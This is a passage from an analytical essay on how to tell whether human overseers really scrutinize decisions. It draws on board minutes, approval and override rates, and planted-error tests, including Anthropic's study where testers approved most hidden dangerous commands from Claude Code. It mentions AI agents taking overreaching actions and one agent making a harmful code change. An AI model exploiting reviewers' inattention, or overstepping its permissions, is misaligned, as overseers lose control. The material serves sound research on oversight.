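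A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and obtained the company's records. VanHofwegen's case brief on *Marchand v. Barnhill* reports that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, and that the board's minutes for that year did not mention them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular agenda time for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such problems to it. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the suit alleged that increasingly serious deficiencies in the company's safety controls had emerged, with no record that the board had discussed them.

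Two courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, drew opposite conclusions from these records. The lower court dismissed the case. According to a summary on JD Supra, it found that the board had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system, since the board had received reports on the company's operations from managers and outsiders. In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

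If shareholders can plausibly allege that a board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, a court may infer that the board did not try in good faith to oversee the company. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central passage of the ruling.

The lower court had looked at what information the directors received, while the Supreme Court looked for something they had done to find out about food safety. This difference is close to the distinction between presence and inquiry, but the Supreme Court did not require directors to keep asking questions. A rule requiring managers to report every positive listeria test would have helped the directors' case. With such a rule, directors in effect ask the question in advance, so nobody needs to remember to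 ask it later.

### Boeing and the wrong questions

Boeing's board minutes recorded plenty of discussion after the first crash of a 737 MAX in October 2018. According to a JD Supra summary of a shareholder suit against the directors, the minutes showed that the board treated the crash as a matter of publicity and legal risk, put off an internal investigation and did not ask managers for more information. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the suit to continue in September 2021.

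The judge also cited emails in which directors belatedly called for a first meeting devoted to aircraft safety. The emails suggested that the directors had not held such a meeting before and knew this was a gap. Emails like these can be better evidence than minutes, because their writers are usually not thinking about how a court will read them.

Anyone counting the questions Boeing's board asked would also have needed to sort them by subject. A board can ask many good questions about a crash, for instance about lawsuits and the share price, without asking whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Similarly, a committee at an AI developer might respond to a serious incident by asking only how the press will report it.

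Both decisions came at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true and decide only whether the case can proceed. Both suits ended in settlements, so no trial established what the directors had done. As with Enron, outsiders saw these records only because of a disaster, and companies that avoided disaster may have had equally empty records.

### Weavering and the inference from signatures

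In the Weavering case, judges had to infer two directors' state of mind from years of signing papers. The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund, a Cayman Islands hedge fund, collapsed in 2009. Its directors were the brother and stepfather of Magnus Peterson, whose London firm managed the investments. Much of the fund's reported value came from contracts with another company linked to Peterson, and that company could not pay.

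In 2011 the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands held the two directors liable for $111 million. The trial judge found that for about six years they had signed what others put in front of them and had done almost nothing to supervise the fund. He inferred that this was a deliberate choice. That inference decided the case, because the fund's articles protected its directors from liability for losses unless they were guilty of "wilful neglect or default".

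The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal overturned the award in 2015. It accepted that the directors had failed to exercise reasonable care, but found that the evidence did not justify concluding that they had done so wilfully. A wilful failure would have required them to know that they were breaching their duties, or not to care whether they were.

The appeal therefore changed what the directors owed, but not the finding that they had failed as supervisors. Their long run of signatures without questions was good evidence that they were not examining the fund's business, but much weaker evidence of why. They may have trusted a relative, misunderstood the job or decided not to do it.

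### Who writes the minutes

One objection to using minutes as evidence is that the people being judged control them. A company employee or lawyer usually drafts the minutes and the directors approve them, all knowing that a court may read them.

Lawyers drew this lesson from the rulings. Two months after the Blue Bell decision, Jones Day told boards to "be sure your efforts and records reflect this clear priority". Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020), two Delaware lawyers, wrote that boards need to document their deliberations well enough to show that they have met their duty of oversight. Less than two weeks after the Boeing decision, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form the company can give to shareholders who demand its records. The Association of Corporate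 Counsel (2025) was still advising company lawyers on how much detail minutes should contain, especially on critical subjects such as legal compliance risk.

None of this is advice to invent anything, and some boards probably did start to oversee safety better. But once every well-advised board has a paragraph on safety in its minutes, the paragraph is weaker evidence of the board's diligence. Suppose, for example, that half of all boards are diligent, half are nominal, and a ruling changes how many of each record a safety discussion.

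| | Diligent boards that record a discussion | Nominal boards that record one | Chance that a board with such a record is diligent | Chance that a board without one is diligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| After the ruling | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

Since the ruling changed how boards draft their minutes, a recorded safety discussion barely helps to show whether a board scrutinized safety. Its absence is now a stronger warning than before, because only a very careless board would still leave it out. The Delaware courts drew their inference from what was missing, so it should remain more reliable than an inference from what the minutes contain.

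Minutes can also leave out real scrutiny. At one of the Israeli companies, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eventually agreed among themselves that the company needed someone else, and several told the chief executive so. The chief executive found another job and left with the company's public thanks. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reconstructed these events partly from short interviews with directors. At a company whose minutes only summarise meetings, a reader might have found no trace of the pressure.

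### Are specific requests harder to fake?

Some entries in minutes are much easier to invent than others. A secretary can write "the committee held a full discussion of safety" in a few seconds, and nobody can disprove it. A specific request is harder to fake because it should leave other records. If the minutes state that a member asked for the results of 14 excluded test runs, that an engineer sent them four days later and that the committee postponed its vote, there should also be an email, a dated file and a delay in the release schedule. Faking the entry would require several people to cooperate, and any of them might later admit it under oath.

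This is a good argument for giving specific entries more weight, but it applies mainly to fabricated entries. Managers can make the record look good without lying. They can leave an unimportant table out of the file, suggest that a member ask for it, and supply it at the next meeting. The request, the answer and the email will all be genuine, although nobody has examined anything that might have stopped the release. Specific questions also take less effort if software can produce a page of them from the file in a minute.

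Follow-up questions are harder to stage than first questions. A member has to read an incomplete answer to notice what is missing, so a second request that names the gap is good evidence that they read it. Managers could stage such a request too, but only by delaying a decision they want. The best entries to look for are therefore those in which an answer led to another question, a condition or a postponement.

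None of the studies or rulings tested how often boards invent or stage such entries, so the claim that follow-up is more reliable rests on this reasoning about how much effort faking them would take. Researchers could test the claim by comparing minutes with emails and recordings disclosed in lawsuits.

### What an AI review body's record should contain

A record that could support a judgement about scrutiny would have to let someone reconstruct what members knew, what they tried to find out and what difference it made. For each important decision, an AI review body would need to keep:

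- the file exactly as members received it, with the date on which they got it
- the options before them, including delay, release with restrictions and no release
- every request for further information, with the name of the member, the date and the part of the file that prompted it
- the answer, who gave it and when, or a note that no answer came
- any follow-up, and any change to the decision or its conditions that resulted
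- objections that members raised in discussion, even if they later voted with the majority
- standing rules on what staff must report without being asked, such as failed safety tests and security incidents
- a list of the relevant incidents and test failures that staff knew about on the day of the decision, whether or not the members did
- the first draft of the minutes, its author and all later changes.

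Known incidents should be listed in the record. Blue Bell's shareholders had to assemble that list themselves by comparing what managers had received with what the minutes mentioned. If staff knew of ten failures and the committee heard of two, either the reporting rules are poor or somebody broke them, and the members should have wanted to know which. Dropped objections also belong in the record because, in the Israeli minutes, directors often disagreed in discussion and then voted with the majority. At one company, the board wanted to cut the budget heavily but approved it in full after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence.

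Members who expect hostile lawyers to read every question in a record this detailed may stop asking the awkward ones, or ask them by telephone. A committee could reduce the problem by having an independent secretary keep the full record and giving an outside auditor access to it, while shareholders and the public receive a shorter version. The auditor could then check a sample of the requests against the emails and files they should have produced.

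## Approval, override and dissent rates

Rejections are easier to count than good questions. Software usually logs whether a case reviewer let an item through, and most committees record how their members voted. Such records yield three rates:

- The approval rate is the share of items put to an overseer that the overseer lets through.
- The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the overseer replaces with a different decision.
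- The dissent rate is the share of committee members' votes that go against the majority.

Suppose a bank's program recommends granting 700 of 1,000 loan applications and refusing 300, and an employee follows every recommendation. The employee has refused 30% of the applications but has an override rate of zero. A committee of five in which the same member is outvoted every time has a dissent rate of 20%, though it may still approve every proposal, while a proposal that all five members reject involves no dissent.

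Approval and override rates depend on how many items deserved rejection, as well as on how closely the overseer looks. A very high approval rate, or a very low override rate, therefore cannot prove on its own that the overseer isn't looking, though people often infer this. The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms, may well be right that people mostly "seem to simply accept by default" what prediction software produces in sensitive fields, but a high approval rate would not be enough to show it.

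### How the approval rate depends on the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate of faulty items, *H* the overseer's hit rate on them and *F* the false-alarm rate on sound items. Correct rejections make up *bH* of all items. Sound items are a share 1 − *b* of the total, so mistaken rejections make up (1 − *b*)*F*. The overseer approves the rest:

approval rate = 1 − [*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

Suppose 3% of items are faulty. A perfect reviewer rejects all the faulty items and no others (a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0), and so approves 97% of items. A reviewer who rejects 3% of items at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.03 each. This reviewer also approves 97% of items, including 97% of the faulty ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

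| Reviewer | Faulty items rejected (of 30) | Sound items rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half the faults | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The approval rate is more useful if someone knows roughly what share of items are faulty (the base rate). A reviewer cannot catch more faulty items than they reject in total, so their hit rate, the share of faulty items they reject, is at most the rejection rate divided by the base rate. If 20% of items are faulty and the reviewer approves 97%, the hit rate cannot exceed 15%. A reviewer who rejects 10% of items when only 3% are faulty must be rejecting some sound ones.

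Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. If an approval rate rises from 90% to 97%, the reviewer may have become careless, or the developer may have fixed the system.

The approval rate for faulty items alone would be far more informative, since it equals 1 − *H*. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants in the group that relied on human approval allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions by an AI agent (40.3%), so their hit rate was about 60%. The researchers could calculate this because they knew which actions were overreaching.

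### Commands and plans in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the tool presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, although it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Neither rate reveals much alone, but they are more informative together because they come from users of the same tool doing the same kind of work. Someone who approves every command might be timid, trust the tool blindly, or not care about the project, but such a person would presumably approve plans as well. The 39% shows that many users are willing to say no, which makes it more likely that something about the permission prompts explains why users so rarely reject them.

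Perhaps few commands deserve rejection. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the tool asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Programmers do these things all day. Anthropic tested its automated check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and counted the 0.4% that the check blocked as false alarms, so it evidently regarded nearly all the actions as harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer looking only for danger would approve 99.9%. Users who reject 3% would then be rejecting mostly for other reasons, such as a command that does the wrong job.

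A user may also reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way, and little is lost if the work hasn't started. The 39% is therefore not a rate of detected faults.

Plans are also easier to judge because they describe in ordinary language what the tool would do, while a short command can hide its effects, as in the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed. Some of the people behind the 97% may therefore have read the prompt and learned nothing from it.

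The permission prompts that users still see are a selected sample. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If careless users have switched their prompts off, the remaining approvals come from more careful users. If users have exempted only commands they know to be safe, the remaining prompts are for riskier commands than average. In both cases, the approval rate would probably have been even higher without this selection.

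Anthropic also pooled both rates over all users, so it is unclear whether the people who reject many plans are the same people who approve most of the commands. Calculating both rates for each person would show how many approve every command but regularly send back plans. Comparing a user's responses to different commands would also help, because somebody who rejects requests to delete files much more often than requests to list them is probably reading the prompts. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoided most of these problems by measuring the hit rate directly.

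Users can also object outside the approval prompts by interrupting the tool. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that experienced users more often let the tool work without asking for approval than new users did (over 40% compared with about 20%), but also interrupted it more often (in 9% of turns compared with 5%). Tracking only approvals would make these experienced users look as if they had stopped supervising.

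### Override rates in Poland and Catalonia

Public authorities had similar figures long before AI agents. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software recommended a profile by scoring the answers to 24 questions, most of which a caseworker entered during an interview. Caseworkers made the final choice, but changed the recommended profile in fewer than 4% of cases.

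The staff rarely objected to the software, even though 44% of them said it was useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff who were critical of the software seldom overrode it. They found reasons in the policy and in how the job centres were organised, and also found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it.

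Caseworkers had to justify choosing a different profile from the recommended one, but not accepting it. They could avoid giving a justification by choosing answers that would lead to the profile they wanted. The log would then show agreement, although the caseworker had in effect overruled the software. GISWatch reports that some staff did adjust profiles to meet the client's expectations, while others treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker. Both kinds of caseworker would have had a very low override rate.

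Even so, 4% looks low for this tool. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. A formula designed to produce fixed proportions probably put more than 4% of people in the wrong group. The caseworkers were therefore a weak safeguard, whether or not they were paying attention.

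Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, which helps determine who gets parole. About a hundred "validators" check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues have entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a Catalan official who said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure is the official's estimate, not a published statistic, and it concerns the risk level rather than the parole decision.

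That agreement seems alarming given the tool's record. In data from a 2014 official report, 43% of the inmates who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk, and more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. If every wrong prediction counted as a faulty item, the validators would have missed most of them.

But a rating can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If one in five inmates with a certain history reoffends, a warning about all five will be wrong four times, and the validators have no way of knowing which four. A fair test of the validators would have to use ratings that were already faulty when they saw them, for instance because a colleague had entered the wrong conviction. The high agreement could also be innocent. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, and two competent assessments of the same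 file will often agree.

Other overseers may see a fault but leave it uncorrected. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may choose not to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

### When overrides make decisions worse

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that several 2025 studies found people frequently overriding AI recommendations. It also discusses evidence that racial bias may explain some departures from the software's advice.

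In a large study of whether human oversight prevents discrimination, Gaudeul found that overseers followed a discriminatory AI system, but also overrode a fair one to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Some of them may have examined each case closely but looked for the wrong thing, and a high override rate would have made them look like excellent overseers.

Human discretion can also help. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared the decisions of staff who used an algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone. The staff's decisions showed smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and economic status in which families the authorities investigated.

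Which recommendations people override matters more than how often they override them. At an American child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect risk score, staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. Their decisions changed with the quality of the advice, which is much better evidence that they were examining the cases than any overall override rate.

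### Who dissents on Chinese boards

Members of a committee vote on the same proposals, so a difference between two members' dissent rates cannot be due to one of them seeing worse proposals. Most boards don't publish individual votes, but Chinese listed companies must disclose any objection an independent director makes to a proposal, along with the director's reasons.

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these disclosures from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposal. Those with more at stake in their careers, such as younger directors, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters eventually gained more outside career opportunities and ran a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Their objections improved governance mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of them and reacted.

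*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, also 2016) found that directors objected more often once the chair who had appointed them was gone, and in the last 60 days before either they or the chair left the board. Objecting had probably become less risky for them, and some of their earlier silence probably came from dependence on the chair. It is unlikely that proposals suddenly became worse, or directors more attentive, just as someone was about to leave.

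The two studies reached different conclusions about how dissent affects a director's career. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to drop out of the market for directorships, while Jiang and colleagues found that the market rewarded them. Both effects could exist, because a director might lose some opportunities at first and gain others later, or because companies with something to hide might avoid dissenters while other companies seek them out. But a director deciding how to vote cannot count on being rewarded for dissent.

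A director's rank on the board also seems to matter. Chinese companies list their directors in order of rank, and *Board Hierarchy, Independent Directors, and Firm Value* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2016) found that independent directors near the top of the list were more likely to vote against management.

Failing to dissent can also cost directors money. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered five former or serving independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had falsified its accounts, to share liability for investors' losses of about 2.46 billion yuan. Each was liable for up to 5% or 10% of the total. Many independent directors at other companies resigned in the following weeks. After a ruling like this, directors have a reason to vote against anything that looks doubtful, whether or not they have examined it, so an increase in dissent would partly reflect self-protection.

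### Objections that never reach a vote

An objection can also change a proposal before the vote. In the minutes of Israeli boards, some directors argued against a proposal and then voted with the majority. A better example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide in secret whether the government may monitor suspected foreign spies and terrorists, usually after hearing only from the government.

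The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, according to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress. That is an approval rate of about 99.97%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

Reggie Walton, presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, described its review process in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013. The government normally submitted a draft about a week before the final application. The court's lawyers studied the draft, asked the government for more information and wrote an analysis for the judge. If the judge was unlikely to approve, the government could amend the application or never submit it. The annual statistics covered only final applications, so they left out most of the court's objections.

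Walton also had the court count the changes. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. The count excluded corrections of typing errors.

A 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, led to fuller statistics, which the Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes. They show how much the approval rate depends on what counts as approval. These are the figures for 2017:

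| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without modification | 1,147 | 71% |
| Granted with modifications | 391 | 24% |
| Denied in part | 50 | 3% |
| Denied in full | 26 | 2% |

The court turned down only 2% of applications, but it left only 71% of them unchanged. The second figure is better evidence that somebody read the applications, though it is not conclusive. Government lawyers who expect cuts may ask for more than they need, and the changes may be minor.

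Changes to surveillance applications do not prove that the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court catches the most serious faults. In 2016 and 2017 it approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that these applications contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. The judges depended on the FBI for the facts, so their lawyers could question what a draft contained but had little chance of noticing what the FBI had left out.

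Review bodies at AI companies could keep similar statistics by comparing each proposal as staff first submitted it with the version put to a vote, and by counting the proposals staff withdrew. A committee that approves every final release plan may have forced changes to half of them or to none.

### Why a target for overrides backfires

An employer worried about inattentive reviewers might require each of them to override at least 5% of recommendations. If only 1% are faulty, a perfect reviewer of 1,000 recommendations would override 10 and miss the target of 50. To meet it, this reviewer would have to reject 40 sound recommendations as well. A colleague could also meet it by picking 50 at random without opening a file, with only about a 40% chance of catching any of the 10 faulty ones. If the recommendations concern loans or benefits, the unnecessary overrides harm applicants.

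A rejection target will lead some reviewers to look for the worst items, especially if they care about the work. But rejecting items at random is faster and counts the same toward the target, so the target puts the most pressure on the reviewers who were not already looking. An employer also can't set a sensible target without knowing how many recommendations are faulty, and an employer who knew that would have little need for a target.

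*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two alternatives. Reviewers can document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, which removes the incentive to approve just to avoid paperwork. Someone else can also audit a sample of the agreements. In the earlier example, 3% of 1,000 items were faulty and several reviewers each approved 970. An auditor who rechecked 200 of one reviewer's approvals would find about six faulty items if the reviewer had rejected at random, about three if the reviewer had caught half the faults, and none if the reviewer had caught them all.

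## Tests with planted errors

A planted error is a faulty item that a tester mixes in with real ones to see whether the overseer catches it. It puts the counterfactual test into practice, because the tester can observe whether the overseer objects to a bad item instead of guessing.

The tester knows which items are faulty, so they can calculate a reviewer's hit rate without knowing how common real faults are. A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of about 80%, whether one real item in ten is faulty or one in ten thousand. An auditor who rechecks past approvals may have to read thousands of items to find a few real faults.

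In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change by an AI agent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. One such success doesn't show what share of harmful changes reviewers catch, because nobody counts the ones they miss.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind on people who approve an AI agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

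The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which determines the remaining numbers in the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

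People noticed what the software missed in only 6 of 116 cases (about 5%), an even lower rate than for the commands as a whole.

About 17% of people who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the two groups, since each person saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

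Because each tester had only one item, the experiment also cannot show how attention varied between testers. One tester in seven may have read every prompt, or every tester may have read about one prompt in seven. An employer would want to know which, because the first problem calls for different reviewers and the second for fewer prompts.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

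Anthropic also had a product to justify, and the commands in the test were probably much like the destructive and irreversible actions it designed the automated check to stop. Subtler commands chosen by an outsider might have produced a smaller gap. The 13.6% is harder to explain away, unless the commands were less obviously dangerous than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because someone examining one important change is in a different position from someone answering their fifty-first prompt of the day.

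### Detecting faults or just rejecting more

A tester who refused every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Signal detection theory therefore combines the hit rate, *H*, with the false-alarm rate, *F*, in a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1.

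*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains the model behind the formula. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. These impressions vary, but faulty items look more suspicious on average than sound ones. The reviewer rejects every item that seems more suspicious than some threshold, *c*.

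Suppose a reviewer's impressions of sound items follow a bell curve centred on 0, and their impressions of faulty items follow an equally wide curve centred on d′. If the reviewer rejects every item whose impression exceeds a threshold *c*, then z(F) = −c and z(H) = d′ − c, where F and H are the shares of sound and faulty items rejected. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes *c* and leaves d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer who cannot tell sound items from faulty ones has a d′ of 0, however many items they reject.

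| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 6% of items at random | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| Rejects 40 of 50 faulty items and 20 of 950 sound ones | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Illustration from Claude Code | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 |

The last row combines the 13.6% from the paid testers with the 3% from ordinary users, who approve 97% of their prompts. Some of those users' rejections had nothing to do with danger. If people refuse only 0.5% of harmless commands because the commands look dangerous, d′ rises to about 1.5. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by counting how many ordinary prompts the 1,053 testers refused.

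Still, the illustration shows why telling reviewers to be more suspicious achieves little. With a d′ of 0.8, reviewers who stopped 78% of dangerous commands would also refuse about half of the harmless ones, which would make normal work impractical. To do better, they would have to read more closely or get clearer prompts.

d′ does not always remove the effect of readiness to reject. Sterchi and colleagues analysed the decisions of 31 airport security officers on 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. The officers judged some images as they normally would, and for others they were told to reject more readily. Their d′ fell under this instruction, although their ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so the impressions they give vary more than the model assumes.

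A related score, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for this by giving the false-alarm rate less weight, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting it too. With the weight they suggest for baggage images, the score in the Claude Code illustration is slightly below zero, as if people could not tell the commands apart, even though they refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as ordinary ones. Nobody has worked out the right weight for coding commands. Until someone does, it makes sense to publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate alongside any score calculated from them.

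### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports test baggage screeners with fake threats during routine work. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so nobody could judge them by how many they catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a method that many countries require by law. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they found it.

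The airport records each screener's hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if their rate falls below a minimum.

At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the false threats. But some screeners say they recognise projected images by their artificial look. To measure how common this problem was, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon in an implausible place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

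Of the images of loose items in trays, 65% had a flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. An airport could measure the effect by calculating the hit rate for the realistic images alone. Until then, the 88% hit rate may partly reflect how well screeners recognise clumsy image editing.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a far worse result from other tests, a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% detection rate for projected threats come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of unrealistic images. But it is a good reason not to assume that a screener would catch the same share of real threats as projected ones.

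### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research showing that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Their false-alarm rate usually falls along with their hit rate, so part of the effect is that they become less willing to flag a bag.

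The base rate of errors therefore doesn't enter the tester's calculation, but it still affects the reviewer's behaviour. Reviewers will probably do better in a test where half of the items are faulty than in a job where one in a thousand is.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this effect among radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 specialists. This raised the share of cancers in that workload from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the specialists read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers.

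| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The laboratory session also provided a second look at the missed cancers, which helps to separate inattention from inability. The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the laboratory, where readers expected to find cancer, all six found the same seven of these, and at least one found each of the other eight.

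The effect of rare targets seems to be a general feature of human vision and judgement, so it would be unfair to call these radiologists careless. They may simply have become more cautious about raising an alarm. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue at work than in the laboratory (their figures give a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.8 respectively), but 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

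The study also shows how long a realistic test takes. The planted cases had to be rare, so each radiologist saw only seven or eight in nine months, which was enough to assess the group but not to rank its members. An AI company that tests its reviewers in a one-day workshop full of faulty outputs will get results much faster, but they will probably overstate how well the reviewers catch errors in their usual work.

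### A fictitious study for medical ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has used the same method on review bodies. In the United States, an ethics board must approve most medical research on people before it begins. Some of these boards are independent businesses that review studies for a fee. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress what happened when GAO investigators sent three of these boards a proposed study of a fictitious medical device.

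The investigators had invented a researcher with a forged medical licence and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. Their application described a device that surgeons would leave inside women after an operation to help them heal. The device matched several official examples of significant-risk devices. The application was vague in places and mentioned animal tests without including any results.

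One board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Its only notable request was for a consent form simple enough for a ten-year-old to read. The investigators had falsely stated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already cleared the device, and the board took this as evidence that it didn't need to assess the risks further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance.

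The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted to see the animal test results, and one of its employees later called the application "junk". The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. A member with 15 years on that board said the proposal was the riskiest he had seen there and that the members had voted unanimously to reject it.

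Neither the board that approved the planted study nor the one that rejected it had a dissenter, so counting dissenting votes would not have told them apart, but the planted study did so immediately. It also showed that the boards' questions were more than a formality, because the two boards that asked for missing evidence were the same two that withheld approval.

A board can catch one fault and miss another in the same file. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged CV or licence, so the two that did well on the science did no better on the credentials than the one that approved everything.

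Three boards are far too few to estimate how many ethics boards would approve a bad study. The GAO also picked boards with relatively light paperwork requirements, and those boards may have been less thorough than average.

The investigators also tested the US health department. They registered a fictitious ethics board with it, then applied on behalf of the fictitious company for the official assurance that researchers need before they can receive federal funding. The department approved the application. According to Kutz, three employees handled around 300 registrations and 300 applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. A planted error can show that nobody catches a certain kind of fault, but investigators still have to find out why. Here, more attentive employees would not have helped much unless the department also made verification part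 of their job.

### Physicians who knew better than the AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) gets closer to explaining why overseers let faulty items through. In this trial, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand and made them worse with each block of ten recordings.

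| Block | Correct AI recommendations | Physicians' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | Above the AI's |
| Third | 50% | Above the AI's |
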